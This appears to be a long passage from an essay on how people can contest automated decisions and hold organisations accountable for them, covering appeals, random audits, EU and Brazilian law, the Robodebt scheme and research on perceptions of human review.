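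This one case doesn't show that employees generally side with their employers. The second doctor may have faithfully applied a badly written policy, and an outsider bound by the same policy might have done the same. Cigna says its medical directors can and do overturn denials when patients supply the right information. To measure the effect of employment, researchers would need internal and external reviewers to decide the same cases independently.

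Internal review has advantages, even for the complainant. An employee who reviews the complaint already has the file, can often answer within days, and can ask the technical staff to correct the cause of the error. An independent body has to get its information from the controller and may be able to change only the decision under review. Van Terheyden's external reviewer could get his bill paid, but the decision did not oblige Cigna to re-examine other patients' vitamin D tests.

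An independent body has less reason to protect the original decision. This matters most when the complaint challenges a rule that the controller wants to keep. A bank employee may readily correct a misspelt name but hesitate to say that the bank's whole method of matching records is careless. But outside reviewers may not be fully independent if controllers choose and pay them, because they may worry about getting the next contract.

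The best arrangement is therefore to have both, with a short deadline for the internal review so that it doesn't become a way of tiring people out. The internal reviewer should report to someone other than the manager responsible for the original decision. If the bank misses the deadline, Marta should be able to go straight to the outside body, whose decision should bind the bank.

### How much room should there be for exceptions?

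Uniform decisions are easier to audit. Suppose the benefits office lets caseworkers depart from the algorithm only on five listed grounds. An auditor can check whether a ground applied and whether caseworkers treated similar claimants alike. But if mistaken identity isn't on the list, Marta's caseworker can't use the evidence that her file describes somebody else. If the office instead allowed any good reason, Marta would get a proper hearing, but two people with the same facts might get different answers from different caseworkers.

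Studies of American judges show that this danger is real. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consult a risk score when setting bail, and made release without a cash payment the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Judges could override this default, and *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that they did so more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants with the same scores.

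Judges in Virginia received risk scores when sentencing people for certain felonies. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac also found that these judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, despite their high risk of reoffending. This leniency partly explains why they found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending.

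The two patterns look alike in an audit because in both, judges departed from the score more for one group than for another. But they call for different responses, since race is no reason to refuse somebody the default, while courts have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence because they consider young people less culpable. The Virginia tool predicted reoffending, and the judges also considered what defendants deserved. An auditor who wanted judges to follow the score would have counted their departures for young defendants as a fault.

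Later work suggests that the value of discretion depends heavily on who has it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, apparently because they made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

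A ban on overrides would have improved the average decision by this measure, but it would also have lost the best judges' contribution. Accuracy in that study meant predicting misconduct, so it leaves out some good reasons for an exception, as the Virginia judges' leniency shows.

Defenders of discretion can reply that exceptions need not be arbitrary or invisible. The office could let caseworkers consider any relevant fact, require them to write down why it mattered, and compare the results across groups. If caseworkers make many exceptions for the same reason, such as two people sharing a name, the office can turn that reason into a rule for everyone, including claimants who never complain.

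This would make exceptions fairer, but some people will still have a problem that no rule covers. A caseworker who has to give more reasons for departing from the rules will find it more attractive to follow them.

### Which conflicts would better staffing remove?

We can look for other conflicts by imagining that every caseworker at Marta's office is competent and unprejudiced, has enough time for each file, and does not fear unfair blame. Most of the conflict over blame would disappear, because people with real control over decisions can fairly be held accountable for them. A caseworker's signature would also show that they had properly reviewed the decision. In the EU, Marta would still lose her Article 22 rights if a caseworker properly reviewed her case, but legislators could change that by rewording the article.

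Real offices can partly achieve this with smaller caseloads, better training and a just culture, but these measures are expensive. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial manually would mean hiring many more medical directors. If a controller can't afford meaningful review, it should admit that the decisions are automated and not present an employee's signature as a safeguard.

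The problem of loyalty would remain even with ideal caseworkers, since the office would still employ them. But it arises because the same employee has two jobs, and these can be given to different people. The office's own reviewers can find and correct its mistakes, and an independent body can decide the case if the claimant is still dissatisfied.

More staff would not resolve the conflict over exceptions, because even a hundred ideal caseworkers would sometimes disagree about whose hardship is exceptional. The office can make their decisions more uniform by tightening the rules, but each new restriction removes an argument that a claimant could have made. Legislators therefore have to choose between uniformity and room for argument, though they can choose differently for different decisions, allowing few exceptions for speeding fines and many for hardship payments.

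## When do the two purposes support each other?

A claimant who wins an appeal over a hardship payment gets the money, and the benefits office learns that it made a mistake. An office that documents its decisions so that it can answer to an authority also gives the claimant something to base an appeal on. But the office learns little from an appeal if nobody asks why the decision was wrong, and records don't help a claimant who can't see them.

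### What a bank can learn from appeals

Suppose Marta's bank refuses 10,000 credit card applications in a year (the numbers are invented). Of these applicants, 200 appeal, and the bank's reviewers overturn 120 of the refusals.

The number of wrong refusals is probably between 120 and 6,000. The bank would get 120, an error rate of 1.2%, by assuming that everyone who didn't appeal deserved the refusal, but many people with a good case never appeal. It would get 6,000 by assuming that the appeals were typical and applying their 60% success rate to all 10,000 refusals, but people with a good case are more likely to appeal than people without one.

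A random audit gives a better estimate. The bank picks 400 of the 10,000 refusals at random and has experienced staff decide them again without seeing the first result. They find that 32 of the refusals, or 8%, were wrong. If the sample is typical:

10,000 × 0.08 = 800 wrongful refusals

120 ÷ 800 = 15% corrected on appeal

With a sample of 400, the true number of wrongful refusals could plausibly be from about 550 to 1,100, so appeals corrected between 11% and 22% of them. Even at 22%, appeals left more than three-quarters of the bank's wrongful refusals uncorrected.

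Without the audit, the bank would not know that it had left roughly 680 wrongful refusals in place. If only 100 people appealed the next year, the bank also couldn't tell whether its decisions had improved or it had made the appeal form harder to find.

The audit has gaps too. The bank can use it to estimate how many people it wrongly refused, but the audit identifies only the 32 in the sample, about five of whom will already have won an appeal. It can also miss rare errors. If a fault affects ten of the 10,000 applicants, a sample of 400 will include none of them about two times in three.

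Auditors who work from the bank's files also can't see what is missing from them. Marta's file contained a default, so an auditor would have confirmed her refusal. The bank learned that the default was someone else's only because Marta sent proof of her identity. If there are many cases like hers, 800 is an underestimate.

The bank learns most by using both the appeals and the audit. Suppose 45 of the 120 successful appeals came from people whose parental leave the system had counted as unemployment. The bank then searches all 10,000 refusals for the same fault and finds another 215 cases, a few of which the audit had already caught.

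| What the bank does | Wrongful refusals corrected | Share of the estimated 800 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decides appeals | 120 | 15% |
| Also corrects the errors in the audit sample | 147 | 18% |
| Also searches for the fault behind the 45 appeals | about 350 | 44% |

The search helps people who would never have appealed, including those who lack the time or confidence. It is also the step a bank is most likely to skip, because the employee who decides an appeal may have no reason to tell anyone why it succeeded.

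### Records that give an applicant a case

Marta could dispute the default because the bank told her about it. To tell her, the bank needed a record of the data it had used, where they came from and which rule the system had applied. It needs the same record to show an authority that its decisions comply with the law.

Logs of the review can also help her, since they may prove that the review was nominal and that Article 22 applies. If courts follow the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's approach to Uber, a bank gains nothing by not keeping logs, because without them it can't show that its reviewers did any real work.

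But most of these records stay inside the organisation. The GDPR entitles Marta to her own data and an explanation, but it doesn't require the bank to show her its impact assessment or audit results. Suppose an audit had found that one in five matches by name was wrong. That figure would be a strong argument in Marta's appeal, but she might never learn of it. Stewart's finding that people without access to the evidence almost never won in court suggests this is a serious gap. Three EU laws are meant to close it in different ways.

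### Passengers flagged by software

Airlines that fly into or out of the EU must send their passengers' booking data to a national passenger information unit. The unit's software compares the data with databases of wanted people and with criteria meant to pick out anyone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights organisation challenged these rules. The Court of Justice of the EU upheld them in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), but on strict conditions.

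The Court accepted that such screening has a "fairly substantial margin of error". Staff therefore have to check every match individually before the unit passes it to the police or another authority. They need clear and objective criteria for this check, so that they treat passengers alike and notice discriminatory results. The unit has to document all the processing, including the human review, so that it can monitor itself and others can verify that it acted lawfully. It must also revise its screening criteria regularly, using its experience to flag fewer innocent people.

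These duties concern the unit's control over its own decisions. The Court of Justice of the EU combined them with protections for the passenger. A passenger who receives an adverse decision must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court, though the authorities don't necessarily have to reveal the criteria at that stage. If the case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless this would threaten state security. A judge can examine the human review only if the unit has documented it, so the records kept for self-monitoring also become evidence for the passenger.

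The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human intervention or review. If nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the reviewer can't check the match properly and the passenger can't show that it was discriminatory, which would defeat both purposes. It is less clear whether the ruling also excludes a model that developers train once and then leave unchanged.

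One weakness is that a passenger who doesn't know about a match can hardly contest it. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, observes that the Court seems to have introduced a duty to notify people, but only indirectly. The Court also did not require the unit to learn the outcomes of passengers' court cases. The "experience" that the unit must use when revising its criteria could include those outcomes, but the unit could satisfy the wording by counting only the errors its own staff found.

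### Oversight and review for platform workers

The European Union's Platform Work Directive makes the connection between appeals and system changes explicit. It gives oversight of the system and review of individual decisions an article each:

| | Article 10: oversight | Article 11: review |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The platform, at least every two years | A worker, or in some cases a representative |
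| What the platform examines | The effects of automated decisions on its workers | One decision |
| Who else takes part | Workers' representatives | A contact person who can discuss the reasons with the worker |
| What the platform must do | Change or stop the system if necessary, where it finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights | Reply in writing within two weeks, and correct or compensate for a breach of the worker's rights |

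Article 11 adds that if a decision has infringed a worker's rights, the platform must take steps to avoid such decisions in future. If appropriate, it must modify the system or stop using it. So if Uber infringed a driver's rights by suspending them because of a faulty fraud signal, it would have to prevent the signal from causing similar suspensions as well as restore the account.

Other provisions help workers build a case. A platform must give them written reasons for a suspension no later than the day it takes effect. It must also give its impact assessment to their representatives, and courts can order it to disclose evidence, even if confidential. Finally, it must provide a private channel where workers can talk to each other, which a driver can use to find out whether others have received the same unexplained suspension.

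The directive also reduces the conflict over blame. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline people for carrying out oversight, which includes overriding automated decisions. Workers who complain have similar protection.

A platform can avoid the duty to fix the system, because the duty applies only when a decision has infringed a worker's rights. It could restore an account "as a gesture of goodwill", admit no infringement and leave the software unchanged. Article 10 also doesn't expressly require the platform to include the results of individual reviews in its evaluation. But workers' representatives, who take part in that evaluation, could ask how many suspensions the platform had reversed and why.

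The number may be high. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, report a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and the platform had later cleared nearly half of those workers of wrongdoing. As with the bank's appeals, the survey doesn't show how many of the other deactivations were wrong.

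Most EU workers can't use these rights yet. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia put the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of it, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published work plans. Just before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark. Germany's Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, had asked in September for a bill (Eurofound, 2026).

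The delay matters because a directive does not normally give a worker rights against a private company until national law implements it. The Commission can take late countries to the Court of Justice, which can fine them. In 2025 the Court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistleblowers. Until Germany acts, a driver in Berlin has to rely on existing German law and the GDPR, whose Article 22 is little help if a human reviewed the suspension.

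### Fifty million reversed decisions

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, has led to far more appeals. Article 20 requires all but the smallest online platforms to let users complain free of charge when the platform removes a post, suspends an account or refuses to act on a report of illegal content. This right applies even if a human made the original decision, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone.

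Article 17 of the Act helps users prepare a complaint. A platform that removes a post for breaching its terms must identify the term and explain why the post breaches it. The explanation must be clear and specific enough for the user to use the available remedies effectively.

Users contested 165 million moderation decisions in the Act's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or nearly 50 million, according to figures the European Commission published in February 2026. Courts could not correct nearly that many. But the 30% covers only the decisions that users contested, so it is not an error rate for all moderation, just as the 60% was not an error rate for all the bank's refusals.

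A change in the success rate is just as ambiguous. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a question from a member of the European Parliament, cites a HateAid investigation into how platforms handle reports of illegal content. In 2024, 24% of internal complaints about a negative decision succeeded, but in 2025 only 7.2% did. Platforms might have made better initial decisions, or they might have reviewed complaints less carefully. HateAid also found that platforms had removed only 57% of the illegal content it reported, even after it had used every available remedy, which points towards the second explanation. An independent random audit would be better evidence.

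The DSA also provides for outside checks. Platforms must publish how many complaints they received, how many decisions they reversed, and the error rates of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must also undergo an independent audit every year. KPMG compared these audits and found that auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation duties, with complaint handling under Article 20 singled out as one of the worst areas. So the process that produces the 30% figure is unreliable on some platforms.

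An appeals process may also collect too little information. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. If the Commission is right, users can't supply facts the platform lacked, and the platform can learn little from an appeal except that somebody disagreed. Companies that breach such duties risk fines of up to 6% of their global revenue, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

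Users who lose an internal complaint can go to an independent dispute settlement body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, covers six services and also accepts disputes about harmful content that a platform has left up, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). However, Courthouse News reports that YouTube did not give the centre the original content in disputed cases, so its reviewers had to rely on links from users. A link to a removed video may show them nothing, and an independent reviewer can't do much with a case if the platform holds the only copy of the evidence. YouTube says that the centre lacks the privacy safeguards needed for sharing user data.

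Unlike the Platform Work Directive, the Act does not require a platform to change its system after a successful complaint. The largest platforms must assess and reduce the broader risks of their services, including risks from content moderation, and a regulator could ask whether they used their reversed decisions to do so. Smaller platforms do not have this duty, so they can keep reversing the same mistake one post at a time.

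### From appeals back to design

A controller can correct a faulty system more easily if its developers expected people to challenge it. Design researchers have combined Almada's proposal for contestability by design with related work, and produced a framework for AI systems that remain open to challenge throughout their life. The system itself should have five features:

- safeguards that limit what it can do alone, such as a second system that checks its decisions and refers disagreements to a human
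- controls that let staff, and sometimes data subjects, correct or override its output
- explanations that justify a decision as well as describing how the system reached it
- a way for people to request human review, on their own or through a representative
- tools that let outsiders examine the whole system.

The framework also has six practices for the organisation. Before development starts, the organisation sets limits on the system and assesses the likely harm. It then lets affected people dispute design choices, such as which data should represent them. It tests the system during development, monitors it after launch, trains the people who use it, and accepts oversight by third parties.

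During monitoring, developers treat appeals, corrections and the extra facts people supply as information about the whole decision process, and use it to revise the design. At the bank, the 45 appeals about parental leave would go to the team that maintains the scoring model, and the team would then change how the model scores gaps in employment.

Some researchers suggest going further and training the model directly on contested decisions. This could make the system less fair. In the earlier example, the two groups had equal numbers of wrongful refusals, but 80 of the 100 successful challenges came from group A because its members contested more often. A model trained on those challenges would receive four times as many corrections for group A as for group B, and would mostly learn to stop making mistakes about group A. Developers could reduce this problem by also training the model on the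 results of random audits, which contain each group's errors in roughly the proportion in which they occur.

The framework is based on a small number of academic papers, many of which described measures that nobody had tested in practice, so it is more useful as a list of things to try than as evidence of what works.

### Why Robodebt survived its defeats

Australia had an independent tribunal that could overturn benefit decisions, but its rulings did not stop the Robodebt scheme. *The Right to Contestation* (Collins, Redström and Rozendaal, 2024) describes how Centrelink, the agency that pays Australian benefits, compared people's payments with the income recorded by the tax office and sent debt notices for apparent overpayments of more than $1,000. In 2016 Centrelink removed human oversight and fully automated the process.

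In many cases the only evidence for the debt was an average. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging spreads that income over 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have earned $1,000 a fortnight all year. The system would count some of this as income earned while on benefits and require the person to pay part of the benefits back. People had to find old payslips or bank statements to disprove this.

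Some took their cases to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace Centrelink's decision with its own. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that an average could not by itself prove a debt and that Centrelink had to establish what the person had earned in each fortnight. Carney reached the same conclusion in later cases, and so did other members.

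Yet Centrelink continued to rely on averages for more than two and a half years. There were several reasons for this:

- Each ruling settled only the case before the tribunal.
- The tribunal did not publish its decisions at this first level, so other recipients and their advisers could not easily find or cite them.
- The government could have appealed to the tribunal's second level, which did publish its reasons, but it accepted the individual defeats instead.

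Most people who received a notice never reached the tribunal. The scheme ended only after recipients went to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded in a case brought by Deanna Amato that her debt had no proper legal basis, and it stopped raising debts from averages alone. By then it had unlawfully claimed money from more than 400,000 people. Collins and colleagues point out that the scheme mostly affected people on low incomes, who are less likely to challenge a government decision.

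A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in 2023. It recommended that agencies set up a system for alerting their senior lawyers to important tribunal decisions. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-level social security decisions that reach significant legal conclusions.

However, better communication might not have been enough. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with social security law, so some officials already had the information that the tribunal's rulings would have given them. But they faced no forum, in Bovens's sense, that could question them about the scheme as a whole and impose consequences. The tribunal could cancel one person's debt, but it had no power to ask why Centrelink was still sending the same notice to other people.

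### What has to be in place

Contestability and accountability can therefore exist side by side without helping each other. For appeals to improve a controller's decisions, and for its records to help the people who appeal, five conditions have to hold:

1. The controller records the reasons for each decision in enough detail for someone else to dispute them.
2. The data subject, or a representative or court acting on the case, can get hold of that record. YouTube's refusal to share content shows how easily a review can fail here.
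3. Whoever overturns a decision records the cause of the error. "Overturned" is enough for Marta to get her card, but the bank needs to know that its system matched her by name alone.
4. Someone with the power to change the system receives these findings and has to respond to them. Robodebt failed on this condition above all.
5. The controller also checks a random sample of the decisions that nobody contested.

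The GDPR provides for the first condition and, since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, for much of the second. It is vaguer about the others. Its preamble says controllers should correct the factors that make personal data inaccurate and minimise the risk of errors, but no article expressly requires a bank to look for other victims of a mistake that one customer has proved.

An authority could still derive such a duty from the accountability principle, at least for serious errors. Before Marta's appeal, the bank could say it did not know its system confused people who shared a name. Now that the bank has the evidence in its files, it will struggle to demonstrate that it takes reasonable steps to keep its data accurate if it changes nothing.

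## Does the reviewer have to be human?

None of those five conditions requires a human to decide the appeal. Marta's bank could use software to compare her date of birth with the one in the default record, remove the default, rerun the credit assessment and log the cause of the error. She would have her card within minutes, and the bank would have learned that its system matches people by name alone. Article 22(3) of the GDPR entitles her to human intervention if she asks for it, so an EU bank could offer automated review only as a first step. Legal scholars disagree about whether the law should require a human reviewer.

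### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) examines decisions by American public authorities about benefits, bail and similar matters, and finds no general justification for a right to have a human make them. Huq points out that people already take part in every machine decision, because they choose the data and design the system. A right to some human involvement would therefore add nothing unless it required a human to judge the case after the machine has classified the person.

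Huq doubts that human review makes decisions more accurate. In studies of probation, officers who overrode a risk-assessment tool made its predictions worse. Until 2005, federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court let judges depart from them, the differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. Some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

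A human reviewer does not necessarily show people more respect than an automated one. A claimant who has to explain her poverty to a hurried official may feel more humiliated than one who enters the same facts in a form, and the official may dislike her.

Catherine Taylor's case is harder to answer. Taylor, who lived in Arkansas, applied for federal housing assistance and was wrongly flagged by an automated background check. The mistake was discovered only because one official made the effort to investigate. Huq replies that people whom the system rightly refused will appeal too, and that a reviewer can't always distinguish them from people it wrongly refused. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* makes the same point about school grades. If most objections come from wealthy parents whose children deserved their low grades, appeals could increase the number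 of wrong grades.

The earlier example of a bank that refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, shows when this would happen. If 20% of each group contest, the reviewer receives 20 good cases and 180 bad ones. Approving 80% of the good cases corrects 16 errors. The total number of errors falls only if the reviewer wrongly approves fewer than 16 of the other 180:

16 ÷ 180 = 8.9%

A reviewer who gives in to one bad case in ten creates 18 errors while correcting 16. This count gives equal weight to wrongly granted and wrongly refused cards, though the bank and Marta may weigh them differently. The limit is the same for a human reviewer and a program, which is a reason to test both.

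Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The system must not rely on flawed training data, and it must meet the industry's usual performance standards and respect due process, privacy and equality. On this view, Taylor should ask whether the system was flawed rather than whether it made a mistake about her. Huq calls the proposal tentative and leaves much of the detail to later work.

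A system can meet such a standard and still fail Marta. A credit score is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the applicants it rates as a 10% risk default. The bank's score could pass that test across 10,000 applicants even though one file describes the wrong person. Better matching would fix the error, but an audit of the bank's files would not reveal it. Huq accepts that individual reviews might help to detect systemic faults, alongside audits. They may be the only means of detecting errors like Marta's, so the bank needs a way to get facts from the people it refuses. This is a good reason to give applicants a hearing, but it does not yet show that a human must conduct it.

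Huq also limits the argument to decisions that suit a machine. In his view, authorities should not automate a decision if there is nothing measurable to predict, or if it involves moral judgement. Predicting credit risk meets these conditions more easily than judging whether someone's hardship is exceptional. Solove and Matsumi (2024) would leave less to machines, because they think decisions about people generally involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle. They add that a system which relies too much on what it can quantify changes the nature of the decision. But they acknowledge that people often review algorithmic output badly.

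### Should those who judge be liable to be judged?

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend human judgement without relying on its accuracy. They expect the argument that humans catch errors machines miss to "wear thin" as the technology improves. They rely instead on an idea of democratic equality they call role-reversibility, which holds that people who make decisions should themselves be exposed to decisions of the same kind. A juror in a criminal trial, for example, knows that they could one day be the defendant. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson suggest, half in jest, that the courts will be ready for robot judges once they have robot defendants, since a machine cannot be put on trial.

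Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) connect this idea with mercy in a sequel, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*. They consider mercy essential to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. Huq had already dismissed mercy as a basis for a right to a human decision, since nobody is entitled to mercy. That argument is insufficient, because a prisoner who has no right to a pardon can still reasonably want the request to go to someone capable of granting one.

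Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that role-reversibility is valuable for what it achieves, and that a system with AI judges might achieve the same things in another way. One way might be to apply role-reversibility to the people who write the rules. Legislators would have a reason to make a sentencing system humane if it could also sentence them.

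Role-reversibility is most convincing for criminal punishment, the example Brennan-Marquez and Henderson develop. It also has some force for welfare benefits, because a caseworker might lose their job and need the same payment. It has less force for bank loans, because a lender that turns down a customer is not governing her. The possibility of reversal is also not enough by itself. Cigna's medical directors can fall ill like anyone else, but nothing prompts a doctor who signs off a batch of denials without opening the records to imagine being the patient.

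### Brazil's review without a reviewer

Brazil's data protection law of August 2018 gave people the right to have a natural person review decisions made solely by automated means. Later that year, the government removed the words "by a natural person" through a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect immediately but needs congressional approval. Congress restored the requirement, but the President vetoed it in 2019. Article 20 therefore grants a right to request a review without requiring a human reviewer. Wimmer and Doneda (2021), in *"Falhas de IA" e a Intervenção Humana em Decisões Automatizadas*, describe a continuing debate about whether one automated decision may serve as the review of another.

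The President justified the veto by arguing that human review of every such decision would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would disrupt credit-risk analysis. Consumers would then get less credit on worse terms, which would affect inflation and monetary policy. But the vetoed paragraph required the data protection authority to consider a company's nature and size, or the volume of its data processing, when regulating human review, so the authority could have spared small companies some of the burden. Wimmer and Doneda object to that paragraph because its criteria concerned businesses and had little to do with protecting the individual's autonomy.

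If no human is involved, much depends on what counts as a review. A bank could run the same program on the same data and report that it had confirmed the refusal. It could also correct the data before running the program again, or use a second system that can read letters and documents. The table compares these options with review by an employee who is allowed to make exceptions.

| What is wrong with the refusal | Same system, same data | Same system, corrected data | Second system that reads new evidence | Employee who may make exceptions |
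|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file contains another person's default | Cannot fix it | Can fix it | Can fix it | Can fix it |
| The form has no place for an important fact | Cannot fix it | Cannot fix it | May fix it | Can fix it |
| The bank's rule treats parental leave as unemployment | Cannot fix it | Cannot fix it | Only if the bank lets it depart from the rule | Can fix it |

A program that repeats its own calculation cannot fix a problem, while an employee with the power to fix it at least might. A law that drops the requirement for a human reviewer should therefore at least require the review to consider new evidence, be capable of reaching a different result, and give reasons that answer the objection. Article 20 requires companies to explain the criteria and procedures behind a decision on request, subject to trade secrets, but someone who receives that explanation still needs a review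 that can act on their reply.

Wimmer and Doneda think the human's role should depend on the decision. They consider human involvement ethically necessary in some cases, such as when right and wrong are subjective. A lighter form of involvement may be enough if the system is transparent, open to audit and unlikely to affect fundamental rights. They also take into account whether the effects can be undone, since a right to have a decision reviewed afterwards makes little sense if the decision is irreversible.

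### What each purpose requires

Contestability always needs a procedure that can change the result. For a factual mistake such as Marta's, that may be enough, and a program that corrects the file tonight serves her better than an employee who replies in three weeks. The program could even be more independent than the employee, who works for the bank, although the bank would still choose the program and set its rules.

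A dispute about the rules themselves is different. An applicant who thinks the bank should not count parental leave as unemployment is asking it to change its policy. The bank could authorise a program to make exceptions, but somebody may then object to how the program uses that authority. At some point a person who can speak for the bank has to answer. Contestability thus requires a human whom the applicant can reach, though not one who handles every case. If applicants must first go through five rounds of automated replies, most will give up.

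Accountability requires people in the organisation for the more basic reason that a program cannot face consequences in Bovens's sense. It can generate a justification, but an authority cannot usefully fine it. Somebody at the controller must understand the system, be able to stop it and answer for leaving it on. Green proposes that agencies justify a system and get democratic approval before using it, which would put the most important human decision before the system has assessed anyone.

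These people do not have to look at every decision, as long as somebody audits a random sample. Lazcoz and de Hert's own reasoning seems to support this. If human intervention is an organisational measure that is valuable because it makes processing lawful, fair and accurate, a controller that could achieve this better with a machine reviewer would have no principled reason to prefer a human. The text of Article 22 is still an obstacle, because it treats decisions without a human as the exception.

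A controller that wants a machine to decide appeals should test it as it tests its employees, using files whose correct answer is known. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure, since a program that upheld all 1,000 refusals in the bank example would be right in 900 cases but correct none of the 100 wrong refusals. The bank should also check whether the reviewing program shares the first system's weaknesses. If both use the same faulty register, they will agree about Marta, and the review will appear to confirm the first decision.

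### What affected people think

Many people want a human involved, regardless of the theoretical arguments. The 21 people discussed above, who had experience of letting their homes to tourists, gave their views on who should make the decision as well as on how to contest it. They liked the idea of an AI system that screens reports of illegal rentals, and 13 mentioned its ability to process data. But eight also thought civil servants could correct its errors, and one wanted a person "that can also really understand me".

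In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) then tested these impressions on 223 people recruited online in the Global North. Each participant read one of eight descriptions of how a city detects illegal rentals. In four, the AI system's assessment led directly to a warning letter, while in the other four a civil servant evaluated the output and decided whether to send one. The descriptions also varied the type of model (fixed rules or probabilities) and the source of the data (public registers or camera footage).

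Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, its benevolence (goodwill towards the people affected) and its integrity (adherence to acceptable principles). The combination of human and AI scored higher on all three, although the integrity comparison was not planned in advance. Human involvement accounted for about 32% of the variation in perceived ability, 24% in perceived integrity and 18% in perceived benevolence. Participants also rated the process about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale when a civil servant decided.

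Perceived ability and integrity seemed to account for this effect. With the other ratings held constant, each additional point for ability was associated with 0.42 more points for fairness, and each additional point for integrity was associated with 0.63 more. Benevolence made no significant difference. People thought the human improved the process, but on average they still did not think the city meant them well. They rated its benevolence at −0.49 on a scale from −3 to +3 with a civil servant in charge, compared with −1.68 for full automation.

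The direction of cause and effect is less certain than the analysis implies. Participants rated the decision-maker and the fairness of the process in the same survey, so some may have rated the decision-maker higher because they thought the process was fair. Research on human managers has found influence in both directions.

In the online study mentioned earlier, *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people a loan application process. They found that explanations and appeals made the process seem fairer, but found no evidence that human oversight did.

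Yurrita and colleagues suggest that the human's role may explain the difference. In the loan experiment, a person stepped in only when the AI system's confidence was low, whereas the civil servant in the later study made every final decision. People may care more about what the human does than about whether one is present. But the studies also differed in other ways, including how they measured people's views and whether the decision-maker was a lender or a city, so a direct test would have to change only the human's role.

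Both experiments concern the original decision, but Henrietta Lyons and colleagues studied reviews in *What's the Appeal?* (2022). Participants chose between review processes that differed in who carried them out, how, and how long they took. They preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick outcome. A controller may not be able to offer all three at once. For a simple factual error, a machine could offer a quick outcome and a chance to take part, with a human reviewer available to anyone still dissatisfied.

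### Why a fair impression is not protection

Participants in the rental and loan experiments read descriptions of a process, and no reviewer examined a real case of theirs. They would have rated the described civil servant the same whether the real one caught 60 of 100 wrong warnings or none. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, found that people rated identical assessments as less fair when they were attributed to an algorithm rather than a human. The errors were the same in both cases, so the difference in ratings reflects who people believed had made the assessments.

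An organisation could exploit this by adding a name and signature to its letters, which would improve its ratings without changing any decisions. Adding them could even do harm. Suppose a signed letter reassures people enough that only 10% of those wrongly refused contest the decision, instead of 20%. In the bank example, corrections would fall from 16 to 8 while customers reported being more satisfied.

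Perceptions still matter for other reasons. People who expect nothing from an appeal may not bother to make one, and a public authority needs people to accept its decisions, including the correct ones. But preferences can change, and The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on Huq's article, suggests that people may in time call for AI to make government decisions. A duty to provide human reviewers would then be hard to defend on the basis of preferences alone. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument would be unaffected, because they think a defendant should face judges who could themselves be defendants, even if the defendant would prefer a machine.
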